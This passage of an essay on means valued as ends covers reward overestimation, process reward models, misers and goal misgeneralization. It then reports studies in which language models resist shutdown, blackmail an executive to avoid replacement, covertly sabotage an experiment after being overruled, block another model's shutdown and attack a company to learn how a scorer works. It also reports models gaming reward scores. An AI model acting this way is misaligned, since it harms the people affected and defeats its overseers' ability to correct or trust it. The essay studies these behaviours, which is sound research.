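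Overestimation can also occur in tasks without noise. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) studied DQN, which combines Q-learning with a neural network, on Atari video games that had no randomness. The network's own inaccuracies were enough to cause overestimation. In two of the games where it was most extreme, the agent's scores dropped when the overestimation began. The errors affected the agent's choices because they differed between states and actions, whereas overestimating every value by the same amount would have left those choices unchanged.

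### One estimate to choose, another to value

Van Hasselt's remedy is to keep two sets of estimates and learn them from separate experiences. At each update, the learner uses one set to choose the best-looking action in the next state and the other to estimate that action's value. If an action was chosen because the first set overestimated it, the second set is unlikely to contain the same error. The clinic's program did something similar when it made a fresh estimate of the best-looking route.

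Suppose two actions are each worth 0.5, and every estimate is equally likely to be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low. The higher of the two estimates averages 0.6. The double estimate, which uses one set of estimates to pick an action and a second set to value it, averages the correct 0.5 because the second set is unbiased whichever action is picked.

If the actions are worth 0.6 and 0.4 instead, the higher estimate averages 0.65. Choosing by the first set gives the worse action a quarter of the time, so the double estimate averages 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55. This is below the best action's value of 0.6 because some of the estimates are of the worse action. Van Hasselt proved that the double estimate is too low on average whenever choosing by the first set might give an action that isn't the best. If the second set is unbiased, the double estimate never averages more than the best action is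 worth, so the bound holds again on average, although an individual estimate can still exceed it.

In the roulette experiment, the double estimator approached the correct values much faster and didn't noticeably underestimate them. In a second experiment, an agent crossed a small grid to a goal worth 5 points, and at each step it randomly lost 12 points or gained 10. The double estimator found clearly better policies than Q-learning, but after 10,000 steps its estimate of the starting position's value was hardly more accurate than Q-learning's.

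For Atari games, van Hasselt and colleagues used a simplified version called Double DQN. DQN already kept an older copy of its network, so they used the current network to choose the action and the older copy to estimate its value. The estimates became much closer to the scores the agent achieved, and the agent scored much higher in several games. But a network and its earlier copy share many errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the correction as only partial.

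Thrun and Schwartz had suggested other remedies, such as training the network to predict low values where it has little data, and relying more on the rewards the agent has received and less on its estimates of future ones. For a task whose only reward is 1 at the end, designers could also cap every estimate at 1. But in the table, that would make every step with γ = 0.95 look equally good, so the agent still couldn't tell which way to go.

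### Scoring each step of a solution

A language model that works through a maths problem takes many steps towards one end, a correct answer. If developers reward only the answer, the model gets no information about which step of a long solution went wrong. They can instead train a second model, called a process reward model, to score each step. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) notes that process reward models work well for choosing among finished solutions but have had little success when used to train the model that writes them. The developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, for example, listed process reward models among their unsuccessful attempts.

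Cheng and colleagues blame the usual method of crediting each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. If each score is at most 1, ten steps that score 0.9 each total 9, nine times the reward of 1 for a correct answer. The model only needs to write more steps that score well, whereas the bicycle had to return to an earlier state.

In a real example from training, a solution had three steps of preliminary thinking, then six steps of working that led to a wrong answer. No step scored above 1, but summing the scores gave the three thinking steps credits of about 2.5, 1.6 and 0.8. Most of the incorrect working got negative credit. A model trained on these credits learns to think about the problem without solving it.

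Their alternative gives each step the lowest score from that step onward, except that steps after the worst one get no credit. In practice they approximate this by weighting low scores heavily. In the same example, every step got negative credit, and the first wrong step got the most negative credit. The credit for a step can no longer exceed the highest score for a single step, however long the solution is.

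To compare the two methods, Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on human judgments of individual steps, then used it to train three small language models on about 8,000 maths problems. They tried rewards for correct answers only, for steps only, and for both. When they combined the two, training used correct answers for only a tenth of the problems. The table gives average scores on five maths tests, with step rewards calculated by the lowest-score method.

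| Model | Before training | Answers only | Steps only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

With summed scores, training of the Qwen2.5-Math-7B model collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 its average was about 30, well below where it started. Training with the lowest-score method stayed stable for more than 200 steps. On one of the tests, training with step rewards reached the same accuracy as training on answers alone in about 30 per cent as many steps.

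These results support the diagnosis, although the scores come from the best saved version of each model, which makes methods that later fail look better. Nearly all of the combined method's lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from one test, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 and the other two methods each scored 60. On the other two models, it scored 2 to 3 points higher than the better single-reward method.

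The lowest-score method limits how much credit a step can get but doesn't ensure that the step helps produce a correct answer. With step rewards alone, the model began to exploit the scores again at step 270. It learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. The process reward model gave these replies high scores because it scores each step without information about whether anything follows. A reply with one high score and no low ones rates highly under the lowest-score method, even if it contains no solution. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that used step rewards alone.

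Potential-based shaping would remove the incentive to write extra steps, but not in training that has no reward for correct answers. Suppose a step's potential is the chance that the solution will end with a correct answer. A step that raises this chance from 0.3 to 0.6 earns 0.3, and a later mistake that reduces it to zero loses 0.6. But the theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the original reward's ranking of solutions. Without a reward for correct answers, there is no ranking to preserve, and the added rewards make every solution equally good.

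Adding correct answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems kept training stable in the main experiments and gave the highest averages. But when Cheng and colleagues doubled the step rewards for Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at step 365 even with those answers. The model had started to write long, repetitive solutions that still passed the answer check, and the collapse came only five updates after the first of these. Cheng and colleagues tried giving such solutions no reward, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways their repetition test missed.

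## The miser and the key collector: means valued for themselves

The bicycle rode in circles because its designers had attached a reward to a means. People can come to want a means for itself without anyone arranging it. In *Utilitarianism*, his 1863 defence of the view that happiness is the only ultimate end, Mill gives the example of money. He thinks money is originally no more desirable than a pile of shiny pebbles, since it is worth only what it will buy. But people associate it so strongly with the things it buys that many come to want it for itself. Their desire to own money is then often stronger than their desire to use it, and can keep growing while their desires for those things fade.

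### What the bound covers

Suppose that Horace, a miser, is cold and could buy a coat for £100. The coat is worth 5 to him. The best other use he could make of the £100 is worth 3, so his instrumental reason to keep the money weighs 3. If that were his only reason to keep it, he would buy the coat. But owning the £100 is also worth 4 to him for itself, so he keeps it, by 7 to 5:

weight of keeping the money = value of owning it for itself + its weight as a means = 4 + 3

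The miser values money for itself as well as for what it can buy, so his reason to keep it outweighs anything it could buy him. Suppose 3 units of that reason's weight come from what the money could buy, and 4 come from valuing the money itself. The rule that an instrumental reason can't outweigh the goal it serves still holds, because it limits only the 3. The other 4 don't derive from any further goal, so they count as a final reason like any other.

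Mill would not count owning money as an end separate from happiness. He holds that happiness has many ingredients, such as music and health, and that for some people money has become one of them, which can be more important than anything it buys. Mill had argued that pleasure is the only thing desirable because it is the only thing desired. In the chapter "Hedonism" of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore finds a "naked and glaring contradiction" between this argument and Mill's admission that people desire money and virtue for their own sake. He treats the claim that money is a part of happiness as Mill's attempt to avoid the contradiction. The attempt fails if happiness consists of pleasure, since coins in a box aren't a part of anyone's pleasure, even if owning them is pleasant. But the dispute makes no difference to Horace's choice, because whether the 4 belongs to a separate end or to one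 part of his happiness, it doesn't come from the coat or anything else he might buy.

This answer may seem too convenient, because a defender of the bound could claim that the agent had acquired a new end whenever a means appeared to outweigh its end. The claim has content only if we can tell independently whether an agent values a means for its own sake.

### Taking the end away

One test is to remove the end, or the link between the means and the end, and see whether the person stops pursuing the means. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes someone who puts his car keys in his pocket to drive to a supermarket for chocolate. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, he takes the keys out and orders a chocolate pizza. He still wants chocolate, but the keys no longer help him get it, so he loses interest in them.

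Horace, by contrast, would still refuse to spend the £100 on anything worth less than 4 if he lost his desire for everything else that money could buy, even though his instrumental reason to keep it would fall from 3 to 0. Mill describes a natural version of the test when he remarks that some people want money more as their other desires fade.

Outside a laboratory, the test is hard to apply to money because money serves so many ends. An old man who no longer wants holidays or a new car may keep saving in case he needs a nurse, or because he wants to leave something to his children. Psychologists have tried to exclude such reasons by inventing currencies that can buy only one thing.

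### Points and ice cream

*Medium Maximization* (Hsee, Yu, Zhang and Zhang, 2003) defines a medium as a token, such as points or money, that people receive for their effort and can exchange for something they want. In one of its experiments, according to AcaWiki's summary, students could work six minutes for a gallon of vanilla ice cream or seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. About three-quarters chose the vanilla.

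Other students had the same choice with points added. The shorter task earned 60 points and the longer one 100. Students could exchange 50 to 99 points for vanilla, or 100 points for pistachio. More than half of this group chose the longer task and took the pistachio.

Suppose a student values vanilla at 10 and pistachio at 9, and each minute of work subtracts 1 from a task's value. The six-minute task, which earns vanilla, is worth 4, and the seven-minute task, which earns pistachio, is worth 2. The longer task earns 40 more points, but they don't change this comparison because they get her nothing she likes more than vanilla. If she chooses the longer task because of the extra points, she must be treating them as worth more than 2.

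She may not value the points for themselves, however. Hsee and colleagues explain the effect by three illusions. A medium can make an option look better than it is, as in this experiment. It can make an uncertain outcome look certain, for example when people are sure to receive the points but not the prize. It can also hide diminishing returns, if the points increase steadily with effort while the benefit levels off. Each of these is a mistake about what the points will bring, so the student may be overestimating their weight as a means. She may also have inferred that the pistachio was better ice cream because it required more points. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling students beforehand that they could not exchange their points, and seeing whether they still worked longer for more of them.

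According to AcaWiki, three other studies in the paper had similar results. Spiller and Ariely (2020) treat the effect as established, alongside the finding that people respond to the face value of prices and wages even when their real value is unchanged. Their paper cites the effect as background, so it is not an independent replication.

### More chocolates than anyone could eat

Ten years later, Hsee and three colleagues asked whether people earn more than they can use. Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) describes their method. Participants listened to pleasant piano music and could press a button to interrupt it with a noise like sawing wood, which stood for work. High earners got a chocolate for every 20 presses, and low earners got one for every 120. Afterwards they could eat what they had earned, but they knew from the start that they couldn't take leftovers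 home.

The high earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3. The low earners earned 2.5. These averages imply that high earners listened to the noise at least 214 times and low earners at least 300 times. So the high earners did work less, but they could have earned everything they ate by listening 86 times.

Nobody can predict exactly how much chocolate they will want, so it made sense to earn a few extra pieces. But the high earners left more chocolates than they ate, which is a large margin for error. Some may have pressed the button because they were bored with the music or thought the researchers expected them to.

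In a second experiment, participants had three minutes to read the jokes they earned. If they earned too many, the jokes changed too quickly to enjoy. The best number averaged 6.6. Participants who started straight away earned an average of 11.3, which left them about 16 seconds for each joke. Participants who were first asked how many jokes they wanted earned an average of 6.9 and reported being significantly happier at the end.

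In *Overearning*, Hsee and colleagues attribute these results to mindless accumulation, a tendency to work until one feels tired rather than until one has enough. The Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* reports that they concluded that prompting people to consider the consequences can interrupt this tendency.

The surplus chocolates failed the removal test, since people kept earning them even though they could not eat them or take them home. This does not show that the participants were misers. When people were asked how many jokes they would enjoy reading, they earned close to the best number. The question should have made much less difference if they had wanted jokes in their account for their own sake. The removal test therefore works only if the agent notices that the end is gone. Hsee is cautious about applying the results outside the laboratory,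 and suggests only that people who can afford to stop working for money may keep accumulating it in a similar way.

### More keys than chests

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an artificial version of the problem. An agent moved through mazes containing keys and chests. It picked up any key it came across, and each key opened one chest. It received a reward only for opening chests. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

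The agent usually went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally, it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys it already had, which the game displayed in the top right corner of the screen, instead of opening the remaining chests.

Most of the time the agent only put off opening the chests, though Thorstad describes it as collecting keys and ignoring chests. The delay lost it very little reward. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999 per step. Suppose a maze has ten keys and three chests, and collecting the seven surplus keys delays the last chest by 100 steps. When the agent sets out, a chest worth 1 if opened immediately is worth about 0.905 if opened 100 steps later. The detour would be worthwhile if the agent valued each key at just 0.015 for its own sake.

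*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses the same game, helps explain why training might not remove such a fault. It compares the true goal of opening chests with a proxy goal that also rewards the agent for collecting keys. With three keys and ten chests, each key opens a chest that would otherwise stay shut, so it has a weight of about 1 as a means. An agent with the proxy goal collects keys somewhat earlier than it should but still goes on to open chests, so it does almost as well as an agent with the true goal. With ten keys and three chests, the fourth key has no weight because three are enough, but the agent makes long detours to collect more keys.

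Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent may learn a proxy more easily than the real goal because it encounters the proxy more often. They compare this with human evolution, which favoured people who had many descendants but produced people who care more about food and love than about having descendants.

This fault is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but acts as though it had a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. The definition concerns behaviour, which has two possible explanations here. Keys may have become one of the agent's ends, or the agent may still value them as a means but give them the weight that was correct in training. More training in mazes with many keys wouldn't tell us which, because it would correct either a mistaken estimate or an unwanted goal.

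Another of their experiments shows how hard it can be to identify a trained agent's ends. In CoinRun, a video game, the agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. One part of the agent chose its actions, and another estimated the value of each situation. The estimates were highest at the wall at the end of the level, with or without a coin there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got that far. This suggests that it valued moving right, although its estimates suggest that it valued the wall.

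### Whether broader training helps

Thorstad expects broader training to make faulty goals rarer, and he doubts that a language model would repeat the key collector's mistake. Language models are trained on text from almost every area of human knowledge, and he thinks any current one could explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake. When he suggested this strategy to GPT-4o, it replied that hoarding keys would be counterproductive because the game rewards opened chests.

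Experiments with CoinRun partly support him. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it wherever it was. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the rightmost 20 per cent of each level, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere.

A little variety isn't always enough. In another game, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a small area around that corner, the agent still headed for the corner. It stopped relying on the corner only when the area was quite large.

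The kind of variety also matters. The key collector trained on many mazes with different layouts, but keys were scarce in all of them. More mazes of the same kind would not have taught it to distinguish keys from chests. Broad training helps if it includes enough situations in which the means no longer serves the end. Human writing includes many such situations and many warnings about misers, which favours Thorstad's view. But designers often train language models further by rewarding them on particular tasks, where a means may be useful nearly every time.

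GPT-4o's answer doesn't settle the matter. The model could state what the game rewarded, while the maze agent had to learn this from its rewards. As with the question about curing cancer, a model that recognises a mistake in conversation may also still make it when acting.

The 2025 paper is about how to choose the training levels. An agent's regret on a level is the gap between the best possible result and the result it achieves. A designer who wants to minimise the largest regret will concentrate training on the levels where regret is highest. For a key collector, these would include mazes with many surplus keys, even if such mazes were rare. But keys and chests is a game for small agents, so it can't show how often large language models come to value a means for itself.

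### Valuations that nobody updates

Yudkowsky's account of instrumental value suggests how the high earners, and perhaps the key collector, could have gone wrong. He imagines an ideal planner that always chooses the action with the highest expected value. Suppose his sister has pneumonia, her survival is worth 1, and penicillin raises her chance of surviving from 0.3 to 0.9. The planner compares 0.9 with 0.3 and gives her the drug. It doesn't need to assign a separate value to the penicillin.

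Real planners can't consider every possible sequence of actions, so they take shortcuts. If having a car key reliably makes it possible to drive, a planner can aim for the key first and work out later how to use it. The key then has a stored value, which saves calculation. The planner should discard this value when the usual link fails. For example, someone who needs to get into his car doesn't tear off the door with a steam shovel, even though that would get him inside.

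Checking whether each means still serves its goal takes effort, so it can be sensible not to check. Suppose checking takes 0.1 units of effort, and pursuing a means that has stopped working wastes 5. If the means fails 1 time in 100, the expected waste is 0.05, less than the effort of checking. If it fails 1 time in 10, the expected waste is 0.5, and checking is worthwhile. A reasonable agent will therefore sometimes pursue a means that has become useless.

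An outdated value can also exceed the bound. Suppose a woman once wanted a house so much that saving for it had a weight of 30. She now values the house at 2 but has never reconsidered her saving, so she still estimates its weight at 30, although its true weight is at most 2.

Yudkowsky warns against thinking that stored values become independent of the ends they serve, and points out that nobody stands around opening car doors all day. But he fears that the human brain doesn't clearly separate valuing something as a means from valuing it as an end. "We should ban guns" and "we should save lives" feel like the same kind of belief, although the first is usually a means to the second. People who have forgotten why they began saving may be unable to tell by introspection whether they still want the money for something else or only for itself.

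### Subgoals that become independent

A stored value should disappear when the agent reconsiders it, as it seems to have done for the people who thought about how many jokes they wanted. Some stored values persist longer, and a comparison with organisations suggests why. The founders of a charity hire fundraisers to pay for wells, and the fundraisers hire assistants. At first the founders can dismiss anyone who stops being useful. Years later, the fundraisers may help to set the budget, and the founders may have retired. The charity may then keep raising money even if the villages no longer need wells.

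A person's subgoals can become entrenched in a similar way. Someone who has spent twenty years saving for a house may have chosen a job, friends and habits that suit a saver. These give him new reasons to save and affect whether he asks if he still wants the house. On this account, reminding him of his original goal would have little effect, which fits the miser better than it fits the people who earned too many jokes.

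But plenty of people work for decades at jobs they never come to love and leave as soon as they can afford to, so serving as a means for a long time isn't enough to turn something into an end. The comparison also doesn't show that an agent should let its means become ends. If the founders could ensure, without giving anything up, that the staff always served the original purpose, they would have good reason to do so. Gandhi has a similar reason to refuse the murder pill, since an agent can usually achieve its present ends better if it doesn't acquire rival ones.

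Sometimes an agent's present ends give it a reason to acquire a new one. Mill thinks this is true of virtue, which people first value because it promotes happiness. He argues that they promote happiness best if they love virtue for itself. Suppose a shopkeeper can cheat customers when he thinks they won't notice. He gains 1 if he succeeds and loses 20 if he is caught. He puts the chance of being caught at 2 per cent, so he expects to gain about 0.6 each time he cheats. If the true chance is 10 per cent, he loses an average of 1.1 each time. If he also valued honesty for itself, and gave it a value of 1, he wouldn't cheat, and he would do better in business.

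The shopkeeper's reason to become someone who values honesty for itself is instrumental, so it weighs no more than the ends it serves. But once he values honesty for itself, those ends no longer limit how much it counts. Artificial agents can also benefit from a substitute goal. Langosco and colleagues cite research by Singh and others that found that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy for it. Mill approves of the love of money only up to the point where it does more harm than good, because it often harms other people, whereas the love of virtue benefits them.

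### A frying pan and a famous pen

All of this assumes that a thing's weight can be divided into a part it has as a means and a part it has for its own sake. Some philosophers think the two parts can be connected. Christine Korsgaard argued in 1983 that the distinction between valuing something as an end and valuing it as a means is different from the distinction between value a thing has in itself and value that depends on its relations to other things. In one of her examples, people value a beautifully enamelled frying pan partly for its own sake, but only because frying pans are useful to them.

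Suppose such a pan is worth 4 to its owner for frying, the same as a plain steel pan, and another 3 for its own sake as long as it works. If someone drills a hole in it, she loses interest. The removal test would then wrongly suggest that she valued the pan only as a means.

Value can also depend on history. Shelly Kagan's example is the pen that Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen matters because of what it once helped to do, not because of anything it will do in future. If its owner discovered that it was a fake, he would stop valuing it, but that wouldn't show that he had wanted it as a means. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen give the similar example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. They think the value belongs to the dress itself rather than to a fact about it, such as the fact that it still exists, because that fact matters only if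 the dress is valuable.

A better test for these cases is to keep the end and offer a substitute means that serves it equally well. The owner of the enamelled pan would be reluctant to exchange it for the steel one, although both fry equally well. Horace would refuse to trade his savings for a reliable guarantee that a bank would pay for anything they could have bought. The man with the car keys would happily accept a lift. We could offer the agent in the maze a lever that opened every chest.

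The pan also raises a difficulty for the bound. Its extra value of 3 depends on its usefulness for frying, but the owner might still value the pan at 3 for its own sake if frying were worth only 1 to her. A critic could argue that this extra value breaks the bound, because a reason that disappears when the pan stops working must derive from the frying. However, a reason can depend on something without getting its weight from it. Sarah's promise to visit her mother would lapse if her mother no longer wanted a visit, yet the promise may count for much more than her mother's wish to see her.

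## Language models told they will be shut down

Researchers can give a language model a task, warn it that it will be shut down, and see what it does. The argument about the coffee robot implies that the model has a reason to stay on until it finishes. These tests measure how often a model resists shutdown, not how much weight it gives to staying on. Like the coffee robot with no other end, a model may resist every time even if its reason to stay on is tiny. A model that valued its task at 100 and complying at 101 would never resist, even if its reason to stay on was nearly as strong as its reason to comply.

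### A maths quiz cut short

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, began reporting tests in which models had to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) summarises the results for thirteen models. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

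An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate of shutdown resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the instruction added that it should comply even if this interrupted its task, but fell to 2 per cent when the prompt put shutdown above every other instruction. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* instead reports that Grok 4's rate rose from 93 to 97 per cent under stricter instructions. The figures may come from different versions of the test, because Palisade varied both the wording of the instruction and its place in the prompt.

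Palisade's researchers considered survival behaviour and ambiguous instructions as explanations for the models' resistance to shutdown, but according to Live Science they thought these "can't be the whole explanation". Thorstad finds the high rates of resistance unsurprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He adds that this was one study of one harmless task, and that most of the resistance that remained under clear instructions came from a single model.

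Researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar test in 2025. They ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro and used a stricter measure, counting anything other than going straight on to the shutdown as a failure.

| What the prompt said about shutdown | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
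| Shutdown takes priority over the task, and this is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shut down after handing in the answers | 100% |

Some of the failures were mild, such as trying to hand in answers early. When Gemini received a warning and still failed to comply at once, its written reasoning mentioned a need to finish the task or save its progress. In 89 per cent of these failures, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Once the priorities were clear, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in every run, with at least 500 runs for each model.

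The DeepMind team concluded that unclear priorities explained the behaviour better than a survival drive did, though they didn't rule out a mild preference for staying on. They also found that Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than DeepMind's, even in DeepMind's version of the test.

### Three explanations

The models may have misread the instruction, as the DeepMind team thinks. They may instead have weighed an instrumental reason to keep running against a reason to comply. Or training may have given them a tendency to finish any task they start, regardless of the task's value.

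If clearer instructions make a model comply with shutdown, that doesn't show whether it had resisted because it misread the instructions or because it weighed its reasons. Suppose finishing the quiz is worth 10 to a model, which has a 0.95 chance of finishing if it stays on and no chance otherwise. Its reason to stay on weighs 9.5. Suppose also that obeying a top-priority instruction is worth 15, but the model thinks there is only a 0.6 chance that the shutdown instruction has top priority. Its reason to comply weighs 9, so it resists. If a clearer prompt removes the doubt, its reason to comply weighs 15 and it shuts down. The model weighs its reasons in both cases, and only its reading of the instruction changes.

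The explanations differ more clearly in what they predict when the task becomes more valuable.

| Explanation | A more valuable task | A clearer instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Weighed instrumental reason | Resistance begins once the task outweighs complying | Less resistance, unless the task is valuable enough |
| Trained tendency to finish tasks | Little change | Less resistance if training also taught obedience, but some may remain |
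| Misread instruction | No change while the instruction is clear | Resistance disappears |

None of the three predicts resistance after the task is finished, and DeepMind found none. A model that valued staying on for its own sake, as the miser valued his money, would still have had a reason to resist then, and a strong one when the prompt said a newer model would replace it. Gemini complied in both versions, which suggests that any such reason weighed less than following instructions.

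Grok 4's results are harder to explain as a misreading. An instruction that addressed the conflict with the task left its rate of resisting shutdown at 67 per cent, and only a much more forceful one brought it close to zero. We would expect this if the model was weighing the instruction against the task, although a strong habit of finishing tasks could produce the same pattern.

### Blackmail with and without a conflict of goals

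In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models in fictional companies, where a model with access to company email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In the main version, the model also had a goal that conflicted with the executive's plans. VentureBeat reports that leading models blackmailed the executive in 65 to 96 per cent of runs when goals conflicted. Fortune (2025) gives the lowest rate as 79 per cent, for DeepSeek-R1, so the two outlets may have compared different sets of models.

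Anthropic called this behaviour agentic misalignment. Its researchers wrote, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, that models from every developer behaved this way in at least some cases "when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals".

Avoiding replacement does not always help a model achieve its goal. To separate the two motives, Anthropic ran a version in which the model had no explicit goal and the emails stated that its replacement would have the same priorities and perform better. Most models still resorted to blackmail.

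If the emails were true, a model that cared about the company had no instrumental reason to keep running, just as the coffee robot had none when a better robot was ready to take over.

The models' written reasoning suggests that many of them misjudged this. Some distrusted the description of the replacement. Suppose the company's success is worth 10 and has a 0.8 chance if the model stays on. If the model estimated only a 0.5 chance under its successor, the estimated weight of staying on would be 10 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 3. Others argued that shutting them down must be bad for the company because they had served it well. A few simply asserted that self-preservation was critical, or invented a rule that permitted it. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire to survive, faulty reasoning and distrust of the set-up.

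Misreading an instruction explains little here, because the prompt in this version gave the model no task that conflicted with an order to shut down. In other runs, explicit safety warnings in the prompt did not fully stop the blackmail. A tendency to finish tasks also fits poorly, unless it includes carrying on with a job in general.

In a more extreme scenario, most models took actions that led to the executive's death when they faced both replacement and a goal conflict. Anthropic called the setup "extremely contrived", according to Fortune. A model that gave a human life its proper weight would not have sacrificed it for a company's goal. But the test can't show whether the models undervalued the life or didn't believe that anyone was in danger.

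### Models released in 2026

Fortune (2026) describes Google DeepMind work that comes closer to varying how much a model values its task. When prompts did not emphasise the model's goal, the risk of scheming or sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing. The researchers noted that businesses almost never emphasise goals this way in their prompts.

The weighing explanation predicts this drop, because a model that cares less about its task has less reason to protect itself. But telling a model that its goal matters above all also tells it what the user wants most, which may change how it interprets a later shutdown instruction. A model that misreads instructions would then show the same drop.

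Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that models strongly resisted the shutdown of another model, even though the prompts did not stress the importance of finishing tasks. According to Fortune, Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown in 99.7 per cent of trials when it had a history of positive interactions with the other model. If keeping that model running did not help Gemini with its own task, Gemini had no instrumental reason to intervene and may have been treating the other model's survival as an end.

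In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress against the original blackmail behaviour. They looked for other failures. In one fictional scenario, an agent's task was to run an experiment that would remove a model's internal representations of its own introspection. The agent had already objected, and the project leader had told it the decision was final. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of twelve models.

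Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 times secretly. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models did not interfere secretly in any of 200 runs. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, changed or blocked the experiment without permission in 13 runs but told the team.

Neither a misreading nor a habit of finishing tasks explains the interference, because the leader's order was clear and the agents that interfered were undermining their task. In the main transcript, Gemini later wrote that it had "prioritized my own assessment of the experiment's safety and validity". That sounds like one reason outweighing another, although a model's account of its own behaviour may be inaccurate. Lynch and colleagues warn that they developed the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may have raised that model's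 rate of interference. Gemini remarked in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test.

### Does reward training make it worse?

If models learn to finish tasks by any means, more training that rewards success should make them more willing to protect themselves, gather resources or deceive people. In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues introduced the InstrumentalEval benchmark to study whether training with rewards makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its 76 tasks fall into six categories, including whether models evade shutdown, copy themselves or strategically appear aligned. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for instrumental behaviour, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as instrumental.

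In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) applied the benchmark to 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers. In the last stage, called RLVR, it earned rewards for answers a program could check, for example in maths and coding. Each version answered every task once.

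| Stage of training | Answers showing instrumental behaviour |
|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% |
| RLVR, step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The peak score at step 200 is probably an overestimate, because it is the highest of 14 noisy estimates from the last stage. The versions on either side scored 34.2 and 38.2 per cent. The evidence for the later fall is stronger. Between the first version and the last, 13 tasks went from positive to negative and 3 went the other way. If training made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2 per cent of the time.

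In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent, with 17 tasks changing in one direction and 7 in the other. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. Alparslan and colleagues, who used the full scores and tested only for a fall, found the probability of a chance result to be below 5 per cent for both models.

They conclude that this kind of training doesn't steadily increase instrumental behaviour, at least in this family of models. This counts against a simple version of the trained-tendency explanation. They suggest that rewards for correct maths give a model little incentive to gather resources or avoid shutdown, and that training may narrow its range of answers. Training agents on long tasks, where staying on is often useful, might have a different effect.

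The benchmark is a weak test of how much weight models give to instrumental reasons. Alparslan and colleagues print examples that give the model a goal, such as making a climate conference succeed, without specifying how much the goal matters compared with honesty. One example includes an explicit request for steps that people might not notice, so a model that gives a positive answer may just be following instructions. The model also only describes what it would do. The cap on answer length could also affect the trend, because it may have cut off some plans if later versions reasoned for longer. Two judge models agreed on only 69 per cent of answers on average, and on 55 per cent at the peak.

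### Attacking a company to learn how a test is scored

The attack on Hugging Face by AI agents in July 2026 had real consequences. OpenAI had assigned each agent a cybersecurity task, but some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents given those looked for ways to cheat. They believed that an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the main motive for the attack seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, rather than stealing answers. A summary by one of the investigators (Greenblatt 2026) also lists this as the most common reason.

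The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and used AI agents to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, 44 in exploring whatever they could find and 21 in helping other agents. The main motive of about 60 was to learn about the scorer. METR cautions that its staff didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

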